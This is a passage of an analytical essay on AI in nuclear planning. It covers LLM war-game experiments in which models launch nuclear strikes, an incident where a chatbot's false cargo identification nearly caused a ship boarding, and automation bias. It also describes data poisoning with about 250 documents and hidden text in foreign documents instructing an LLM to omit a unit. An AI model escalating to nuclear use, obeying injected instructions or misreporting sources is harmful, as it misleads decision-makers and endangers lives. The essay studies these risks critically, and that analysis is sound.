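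To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched a nuclear attack in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The instruction to reason in English, which a user might add just to keep the transcript readable, raised the launch rate to 93% from 40% without it.

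Claude's Japanese reasoning often contained moral terms that were not in the prompt, such as "moral cost". In the English runs of the already-won scenario, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. The model writes its reasoning and its decision together, so this does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint. Japanese did not restrain every model, since GPT-5.2 and four others launched in most runs whatever the language.

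### What the menu allows

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments and behaved very differently in each. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne, and launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs. The percentages have different denominators and the settings differed, but such a wide range makes it hard to say how willing GPT-5.2 is in general to use nuclear weapons. Much of the difference probably comes from what each experiment allowed and rewarded.

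| Experiment | Choices on the menu | Pressure in the set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack | Nations with conflicting goals | 0% to 0.2% of actions by safety-trained models; about 7% by GPT-4-Base |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 21 actions, none nuclear | Orders to protect lives and ships and to avoid escalation | Not possible |
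| Payne | 30 actions, including eight concessions | A winner in every game; a deadline in 12 of 21 | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Five options, two of them nuclear | None in the basic version; a threat to survival in others | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Eleven levels of pressure, with nuclear launch at the top | An expectation that the model will win; no retaliation | 0% to 100% of answers, depending on model, scenario and language |

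Touchent deliberately made a nuclear launch the winning move, to see which models would decline it. He also presented the decision as part of a board game, because several models refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. His launch rates are therefore a poor guide to what the same models would advise in a real crisis, but they suggest that calling something a game, as war games do by definition, can remove a model's reluctance.

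A menu can also make escalation more likely by omitting alternatives. In the benchmark, a government could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In a sample of arms-control questions, which originally offered only cooperation or refusal, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Across all the topics, only one of the 40 alternatives the models suggested had a nuclear element.

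Players may ignore peaceful options, as they did the eight concessions in Payne's tournament, but they cannot choose them from a list that omits them. A human player who finds the list too narrow can tell the umpire that a real president would telephone Beijing first, and a good umpire will allow it. An LLM that must return one item from the list cannot propose another move unless the designer provides a way to do so.

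### Peters's case for exploring escalation

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the most direct public argument for using LLMs this way in nuclear planning. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes giving AI any authority over launch decisions or targets. But he wants the Pentagon to use LLMs to work out how an adversary might react to American military options. He argues that planners have to anticipate reactions to events that have almost no precedent, and that if a model can do this better than people, refusing to use it would be irresponsible.

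In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model that contained profiles of Chinese leaders, China's objectives and the forces on both sides might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of a nuclear attack on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several.

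Peters's argument conflates three claims that need different evidence. One is that models playing out a crisis produce escalation that planners can study. The experiments test this directly, and models do escalate in many of the games, at rates that vary with the model, the available actions, the wording and the language. Peters cites Payne's 95% figure to support keeping launch decisions away from computers, but it is also a reason for concern about his forecasting tool. If a model resorts to nuclear weapons in most games, it may well do so when it plays China.

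His percentages depend on the second claim, that a model can predict what human leaders would do. Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, and those people were experts playing advisers in a game without nuclear weapons. None of the experiments compared a model's forecast with a decision by an actual leader in a nuclear crisis. The finding that "pacifist" and "sociopath" teams behaved alike is directly relevant to his proposal to give the model profiles of Chinese leaders, although it comes from models that are now well out of date. Touchent did not test Chinese, but the results raise the question of whether a simulated Chinese leader should reason in English or Chinese.

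The best defence of Peters's position is that people may be poor at this kind of prediction too. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers for comparison, partly because experts can disagree starkly about such scenarios and a fair sample would have to be large. Human forecasts of a nuclear crisis also have the same validation problem as any model of nuclear war. A fair test would therefore compare models with human forecasters on conventional crises whose outcomes are known. The crises would have to be recent or obscure, because the outcomes of well-known crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, are probably in an LLM's training data.

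The third claim is that many cheap runs give planners better insight than a few expensive games. Lamparth and colleagues, Elbaum and Panter, and Payne all see promise in this, though Payne adds that researchers must first calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. More runs do reduce the error due to chance. If a model played the Hainan crisis 1,000 times and China struck Hawaii in 2% of the games, the 95% margin of error would put the model's underlying rate between about 1.1% and 2.9%.

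But that range describes the model under one prompt, and it would narrow in the same way if the model were completely wrong about China. Changes unrelated to China, such as switching models, can move the answer much further. In the benchmark, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use was 8% for one model and 23% for another. A planner who saw only "2%, plus or minus 0.9" would not know that a different supplier's model might have produced several times as much nuclear escalation.

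The probabilities of Peters's four outcomes also add up to 100%, which leaves none for a cyberattack, an attack on satellites, a blockade or an offer to negotiate. A commander could easily overlook this because the total makes the list of outcomes look complete.

LLM games are easier to justify as a way to find possibilities than as a way to estimate their probability. Suppose that in three of 1,000 runs China responds to the Hainan strike by cutting undersea cables to Guam, and nobody on the planning staff had thought of that. Specialists can judge whether China has the means and a motive, and the idea may be useful even if "three in 1,000" is meaningless as a probability. Planners would have to be more careful about ruling out moves that never appear, since the models in Payne's tournament never conceded, although human leaders sometimes do.

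The staff could also repeat the game with several models, reworded prompts and a longer menu of options, in line with the benchmark's recommendations, and show commanders the whole range of results. Agreement between the runs would mean little if one model had also written the intelligence summary the scenario was based on.

None of these experiments tested whether the games would improve a plan, because none gave the results to planners. To test this, researchers could randomly assign planning teams to use LLM games, a human war game or ordinary staff discussion, then have outside specialists play the adversary against each plan and count the moves that surprised each team. Such a trial would cost far more than another thousand simulated wars, which may be one reason why published results often concern how models behave but rarely whether planners learn anything from them.

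## Intelligence analysis

A war game usually opens with a briefing on the other side's forces and intentions. In real nuclear planning, intelligence analysts supply that briefing. They try to work out how many missiles a rival has, where its mobile launchers are, and whether unusual activity at a base is an exercise or preparation for war. They work from fragments such as photographs, intercepted calls and shipping records, and agencies collect far more of these than people can review.

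### From collection to the briefing

If a country moves some missile launchers out of their garrison, information about the move passes through several steps before it reaches a foreign leader, and AI could take part in all of them.

Agencies first decide what to collect, such as which roads a satellite should photograph. Predictive AI can recommend places where launchers have turned up before, but it may keep sending the satellite back to the same places. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for British intelligence, compares this to searching one haystack repeatedly when there is a whole field of them. It also describes a feedback loop in which a biased model steers collection towards similar data and then reports higher confidence in what it finds there.

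At the detection step, predictive AI sorts the photographs by whether they seem to show a launcher. It may mistake a fuel tanker of similar length for a launcher or miss a launcher under a net. Distribution shift can also make it less accurate over time. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded in 91% of cases.

LLMs can translate intercepted messages and foreign documents. A typical error is to resolve an ambiguity without noting it. Chinese strategists use the word *weishe*, which dictionaries translate as "deterrence", both for stopping an opponent from acting and for forcing it to act. An LLM that writes "deterrence" every time will make some threats sound more defensive than they are, whereas a good human translator would probably note the ambiguity.

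Fusion means matching reports from different sources to the same object or event. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from several sensors to reduce false alarms and tell real warheads from decoys. But a mistaken match can cause a false alarm. If software links a photograph of a truck to a radio signal from a nearby missile unit, two weak clues can look like one strong one. The software can also match a new report to an old database entry. Three American senators have asked for an investigation into reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The strike, on 28 February 2026, hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, according to Agahi. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the reported failure.

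An analyst then has to judge what the activity means, and an LLM can draft that assessment. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system trained on past military intelligence may repeat past judgements. If every earlier movement of launchers was an exercise, the model will probably classify the next one as an exercise too.

Finally, someone condenses the assessment into a briefing. An LLM can reduce 20 pages to half a page in seconds, but qualifications are the details most likely to be lost. For example, it might shorten "may be preparing to disperse its launchers" to "is dispersing its launchers".

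### Why most launcher alerts could be wrong

Errors at the detection step deserve a closer look, because a detector can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alerts.

Suppose analysts divide satellite pictures of a region into 10,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a launcher. Their detector flags 95% of the tiles with launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 19 of the 20 tiles with launchers, but also about 200 of the 9,980 without one, so only 19 of its roughly 219 alerts (about 9%) will be correct.

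The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain what is being sought. Only 0.2% of the tiles contain launchers, so even a small error rate on the other tiles produces far more false alerts than correct ones. An officer who has heard that the detector is "95% accurate" could easily assume that each alert has a 95% chance of being right.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector found all 20 launchers, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about ten false alerts, so around two-thirds of all alerts would be correct.

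The detector still saves weeks of work, provided that someone checks its alerts. At two minutes a tile, an analyst would need about 333 hours to examine the whole region but only a little over seven for the alerts.

The chance that an alert is correct also changes with the number of launchers deployed and the size of the search area, though the alert looks the same on the screen each time. If the country sends out its reserves in a crisis and 200 tiles contain launchers, the same detector will produce 190 true alerts and 196 false ones, so about half will be correct. If analysts widen the search to 100,000 tiles for the original 20 launchers, only about 1% will be correct.

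In practice, analysts don't know the true number of launchers, but they can estimate the share of correct alerts by checking a random sample thoroughly against other evidence. In the original example, a sample of 50 alerts would typically contain four or five real launchers.

### When an LLM writes up the alerts

219 coloured boxes on a map look like leads for someone to check. An LLM asked to summarise the same list might write that imagery shows launchers across the region, with a concentration near the northern border. That sentence is clear, but it omits the fact the reader most needs, that about nine in ten of the alerts are false.

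The LLM's input may not include the share of alerts that are false. A detector usually attaches a score to each alert, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the object is a launcher unless engineers have checked the scores against real cases with a similar base rate. If the list contains only places and scores, the LLM can't work out the share of false alerts, but it can still write about the alerts without mentioning that some may be false.

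The concentration near the border may also be due to chance. Suppose the region has 100 districts of 100 tiles each, so the false alerts average two per district. If they fall at random, one or two districts will have six or more. An LLM that looks for the most notable pattern will probably pick those districts, and a reader may mistake the cluster for a deployment. In practice, false alerts would cluster even more, because fuel tankers tend to park together.

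Another analyst can also paste the LLM's sentence into a regional assessment without the scores, which stay in the imagery system. One remedy is to have ordinary software, not the LLM, insert a fixed statement such as "219 alerts; about 9% of past alerts were launchers" and keep it attached to the summary.

### How often LLMs misreport their sources

Agencies do not appear to have published tests of LLMs on classified reports, so the best measurements come from journalism, science and psychology.

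*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest such studies. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

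In intelligence, attributing a claim to the wrong source can be as damaging as getting a fact wrong, because analysts should treat a claim from a satellite photograph differently from the same claim by a defector who wants asylum. However, the news assistants had to search the open web, and a tool that summarises a fixed set of documents should make fewer attribution errors.

LLM summaries of supplied documents can also draw broader conclusions than the evidence supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) tested for this by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original research. A summary might, for example, turn a finding that a treatment "was effective" in one group of patients into a statement that it "is effective". Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised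 in 26% to 73% of cases. LLM summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

This result applies fairly well to intelligence, because analysts choose tenses and qualifiers as carefully as scientists do. For example, "Two battalions left their garrison on Tuesday" describes an event, while "the missile force leaves garrison in a crisis" describes a doctrine, and a planner would use the two very differently.

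Readers have trouble seeing these faults. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people LLM answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy. They judged better when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal estimate of its certainty. An LLM's hedging can therefore be informative, but its default wording often doesn't reflect that estimate.

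Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact rates have surely changed. However, an incident in 2026 suggests that this kind of error still occurs.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September, based on the accounts of four unnamed people familiar with it.

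Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to analyze the ship's cargo manifest and other intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of official reports, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

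Retellings of the CNN account differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot combined classified signals intelligence with public information. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave the chatbot both, while Ynet reports that the system combined them itself. This matters because if the analyst chose the material, the analyst at least knew what the chatbot had been given. If the system fetched it, perhaps nobody knew which source supported the claim about the cargo.

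The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. People are much less likely to doubt a chatbot's answer when it appears under the headings of an official report than when it appears in a chat window. There was also reason to doubt the answer because so few ships carry nuclear weapon components that even a good method of identifying them would raise mostly false alarms.

One source called the report "entirely false" and another said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond to the boarding with force and both governments to then escalate to a large nuclear war. A dangerous confrontation at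 sea is a more reasonable estimate of the risk.

The Indian Express reported that a source had told CNN of similar hallucinations elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some officials said that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. Other sources worried that analysts accept AI's answers without checking them enough, a form of automation bias.

### How British officials react to AI-enriched intelligence

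Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute to study what ministers should be told about the AI behind an assessment. The researchers use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, including LLMs. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise about election security with 16 senior officials, using invented output from a plausible classification system.

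Hughes and colleagues found that the officials were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. The officials also trusted an AI-enriched insight more when an AI-free source they could understand supported the same conclusion. Their technical knowledge varied greatly.

The officials' distinction makes sense for nuclear intelligence, where a machine should be trusted more to find a launcher than to explain why the launcher moved. But the distinction is incomplete because, as the 10,000 tiles show, a detector can identify objects well and still be wrong in most of its alerts. An official who trusts the detector because its task is simple could miss this unless the briefing states what share of alerts are correct.

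Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the assessment readable for people without technical training and making error rates and limitations available to those who ask. They also recommend short expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. The briefings could work well for a posture review or a new war plan. During a missile warning, officials would have no time for one, so they would need to learn the limitations beforehand.

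The researchers warn that agencies that don't use AI could overlook important patterns and fail to give strategic warning, and they cite an American estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. But they acknowledge that checking AI output by hand could use up the time saved. Their study is small and does not cover nuclear crises, and the participants knew that researchers were watching them. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks on AI systems, which any nuclear-armed rival would have a reason to attempt.

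### Decoys, forgeries and poisoned data

A state that wants to protect its missiles can cheaply confuse a detector with decoys. If it added 200 inflatable or wooden decoys to the earlier example of a region with 20 launchers, and each was as likely to trigger an alert as a real launcher, the detector would flag 19 launchers, 190 decoys and about 196 other tiles. The share of correct alerts would fall from 9% to under 5%. Analysts would also have to work harder on each alert, because decoys look like launchers to people too.

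In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, rather than decoys, trucks and other objects that looked similar. An AI detector with more sensors might do better than those crews, but if its developers train it on the crews' strike reports, it will learn to label decoys as launchers.

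Researchers have designed markings that make image-recognition software misclassify an object that a person would recognise at once. An adversary who obtained the software used to detect launchers, or a close copy, could test markings on it until one reliably hid a launcher.

An adversary can also attack an LLM through data poisoning, which means planting material in the data that the model will learn from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to install a hidden response in models of very different sizes. After training, a chosen phrase made the models produce gibberish. Surprisingly, larger models did not need more poison, even though they learned from far more clean text. An intelligence service could easily publish 250 web pages. But gibberish is easy to notice,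 and the experiment does not establish that an attacker could as easily make a large commercial model give subtly false information about one missile brigade.

An attacker may be able to distort an LLM's summaries without access to its training data. A foreign document can contain hidden text that instructs the LLM to leave out a military unit or to describe it as a construction company. If the LLM treats this text as an instruction instead of as evidence, the summary will omit or misdescribe the unit, and an analyst who reads only the summary will not see the instruction.

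Erin Dumbacher fears that a forged video could convince a nuclear-armed leader that an attack was coming. Her essay for Foreign Affairs, published in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg as *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, cites a 2022 video in which a fake Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Two Chinese military institutes also warned, in a study reported in Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

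### RYAN and its computer model

The Soviet Union tried to automate part of its intelligence analysis. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and announced an intelligence programme to detect the preparations. The programme was called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

KGB officers abroad received lists of signs to watch for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to report on blood donation, including the price paid to donors. British donors give blood for free, so officers in Britain had no price to report.

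The list suffered from the base-rate problem. Officials work late for many reasons and governments hardly ever start nuclear wars, so nearly every lit window would be a false alarm. Gordievsky said many of the officers did not believe an attack was coming, but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow received these reports and then asked for more.

The KGB also had a computer model. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest public description of it. The model contained about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. It set the power of the United States at 100 and calculated Soviet power on the same scale. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

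The model was a weighted sum, far simpler than modern AI, but modern tools can produce the same misleading precision. Nobody could validate the weights or the threshold of 40, because no superpower had ever attacked a rival whose score had fallen. Even a perfect measure of relative strength would have been little evidence of whether Ronald Reagan intended to attack. A drop from 60 to 45 would have reflected a decline in Soviet power, partly economic, but it could have looked to a Soviet leader as if an attack were getting closer.

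### The dispute over Able Archer 83

In November 1983, with RYAN under way, NATO held its annual command-post exercise, Able Archer. Staff officers practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, including requests for permission to use nuclear weapons. That year's exercise included new features such as a different message format and periods of radio silence. East-West relations were already very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the first new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

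The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It cited signs that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert. According to American documents released in 2021, the alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for American air forces in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity at the time but advised against raising the American alert level. The board thought this decision fortunate but poorly informed.

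Closer to the event, in May 1984, an American intelligence estimate had judged instead that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that much of their alarm was propaganda against the new missiles. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that the Soviet side recognised Able Archer as an exercise and that the story of a near-war is largely a myth.

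Some of the disagreement is about what "dangerous" means. There is fairly good evidence that certain Soviet units took military precautions, and much weaker evidence that anyone in the Politburo considered launching first. Commanders may arm aircraft as a precaution even when their leaders expect nothing to happen. That would still carry some danger, since a false alarm like the one Petrov had dismissed six weeks earlier would have reached forces readier to respond.

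Historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed, despite having had decades to study memoirs and archives from both sides. For AI, this continuing disagreement matters more than which side is right. A developer who wanted to train or test a model on judgements of nuclear intent would have to label this case "war scare" or "no war scare", and would be treating a contested opinion as fact either way.

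### Finding missiles before launch

Military planners call operations against missiles still on the ground "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a left-to-right timeline. In June 2026, The New Republic argued that AI could encourage such operations.

A 2014 memo from the heads of the US Army and Navy recommended a missile defence strategy that included "left-of-launch" and other non-kinetic methods, which do not involve physical attack. In 2019 the first Trump administration's missile defence review added strikes on missiles before launch to its defensive measures. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised this at the time as a physical version of left of launch that amounted to a first-strike capability. Reuters reported in June 2018 that the Pentagon was increasing its spending on secret research into AI that could anticipate missile launches and track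 mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

The rest is inference from the use of AI in Iran and from the Air Force's contract with Rhombus Power. The article does not establish that the company's software selects nuclear targets or that any war plan depends on it. As a counterexample, Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like nuclear escalation but wasn't. This is a company's claim about its own product, but the mechanism is plausible, since better intelligence can remove a reason to strike as well as provide one.

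Planners have little reason to be confident that a disarming strike would work. In the earlier example with 20 launchers, a commander who attacked every alert would hit about 200 places with no launcher. A detector with an independent 95% chance of finding each launcher has about a 36% chance of finding all 20 (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a single surviving launcher might be able to destroy a city. A leader who believed that an attack was coming anyway might still accept those odds, particularly if told that the launchers had been located but not told the error rates.

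A rival may fear such a strike even if the technology doesn't work. Stanciuc's *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026) reports that Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers who worry that American AI could help detect, track and destroy China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing projected that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that Buckley's investigation records fears and does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles.

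China is already spreading out its forces, though fear of American detection is not its only reason to protect them. Stanciuc reports that it has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July. Fear of detection could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal and, in a crisis, might lead it to send mobile launchers out of their garrisons early. Alerts based on American satellite images would then be correct that launchers were moving, but analysts would still have to decide whether China was preparing to attack or trying to survive an attack.

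## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo could presumably have read the manifest as well. Leaving it unread because the chatbot had already answered would be an example of this bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the analyst did by reporting the false identification. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose an LLM summarises 40 intelligence reports and leaves out the one that describes fuel trucks arriving at a missile base. A reader who relies on the summary will miss the trucks, even though every sentence in the summary is true. In support work, errors of omission are probably harder to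 catch, since a reviewer has no false statement to question.

### The flight simulator experiment

The classic experiment on both kinds of error is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator on a desktop computer, half of them with an automated aid. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or whenever a gauge went into the red.

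The aid announced most of the 100 such events and told the students which button to press, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

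The aid still helped on average. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so the students added almost nothing to its accuracy, even though they had perfect gauges.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94%, but they still left the checking to it. Telling staff that a tool makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them look for the mistakes.

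Professional pilots behaved similarly in a simulated flight when a cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut the engine down. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. An analyst may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having checked an image.

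### Why people stop checking

Workload is one cause of automation bias. Checking takes attention, and the students needed most of theirs for the joystick. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. Intelligence analysts may face a similar problem, and AI may make it worse if officials are right that it has increased the pressure to publish quickly.

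A tool's good record also discourages people from checking it. If a tool gets one answer in 20 wrong, someone who checks every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate tool can reduce the number of errors people accept even if they check it less. If its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and people check less and accept 90% of its errors instead of 60%, accepted errors still fall from 3% of cases to 0.9%. An improvement confined to routine cases is dangerous, because people may trust the tool just as much in unusual ones.

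Explanations can also make people less vigilant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI assistance for people labelling items. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning had less than half the odds of answering correctly compared with unaided people. People who saw only the judgement did not do significantly worse than unaided people. The reasoning presumably made wrong answers look as if they had already been checked. An LLM can write such reasoning for any answer it gives, including a wrong one.

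People make less effort when they share responsibility, and Aviation Today reports that this seems to happen even when they share it with a computer. In Skitka's report, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation among 39 students who answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so some may have been explaining away a poor performance.

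Assigning responsibility does not necessarily reduce automation bias. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A signature block on an assessment creates the formal kind of accountability that had no measurable effect in the study.

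### Cadets, the public and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail. A supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an identification, and the person could switch to it. The researchers described the teammate as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether its identification was right.

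People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to the AI's answer about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as mild distrust among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot. The rates at higher levels of knowledge and experience are uncertain because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rates also include switches to correct answers, so they measure all reliance on AI, not only mistaken reliance.

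Some of that reliance was sensible, because a person who can't do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser who might be able to. On average, people got just over half of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing. Those who got none of the five right went on to switch to the AI's answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the subset of these rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

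Cadets also switched nearly twice as often to advisers described as well tested as to those described as still undergoing testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description hardly affected the matched members of the public. The cadets' response is encouraging because reliance on an adviser ought to depend on testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets also had much better practice scores (77% correct against 52%), though the statistical analysis adjusts for this. Their reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in a university course, and the median cadet finished in 12 minutes. No participant had come to depend on the adviser over months of work, as staff in a nuclear headquarters would. The design also could not detect errors of omission,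 because every adviser either gave an identification or was out of contact.

### Advice from language models

Physicians who consult an LLM may be closer to intelligence analysts, because they read its answer alongside the sources and must decide whether the sources support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with its citations. They judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer and could change their own.

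Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a good exchange overall.

When the LLM was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that no citation supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small. Physicians already inclined to give way may also have judged the citations generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

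The result is still a warning for agencies that see source links as a safeguard. These physicians were explicitly told to judge the sources separately from the answer, which is more than most readers of an intelligence summary would do. Even so, a source that appeared to support a wrong answer was still associated with accepting it. Links help readers who open them and understand the source well enough to see when it doesn't support the claim.

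Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) were only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. On difficult questions where the AI had low confidence, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they were still correct only 29% of the time. An analyst facing an unfamiliar missile deployment may likewise notice that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer.

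### Good advice rejected

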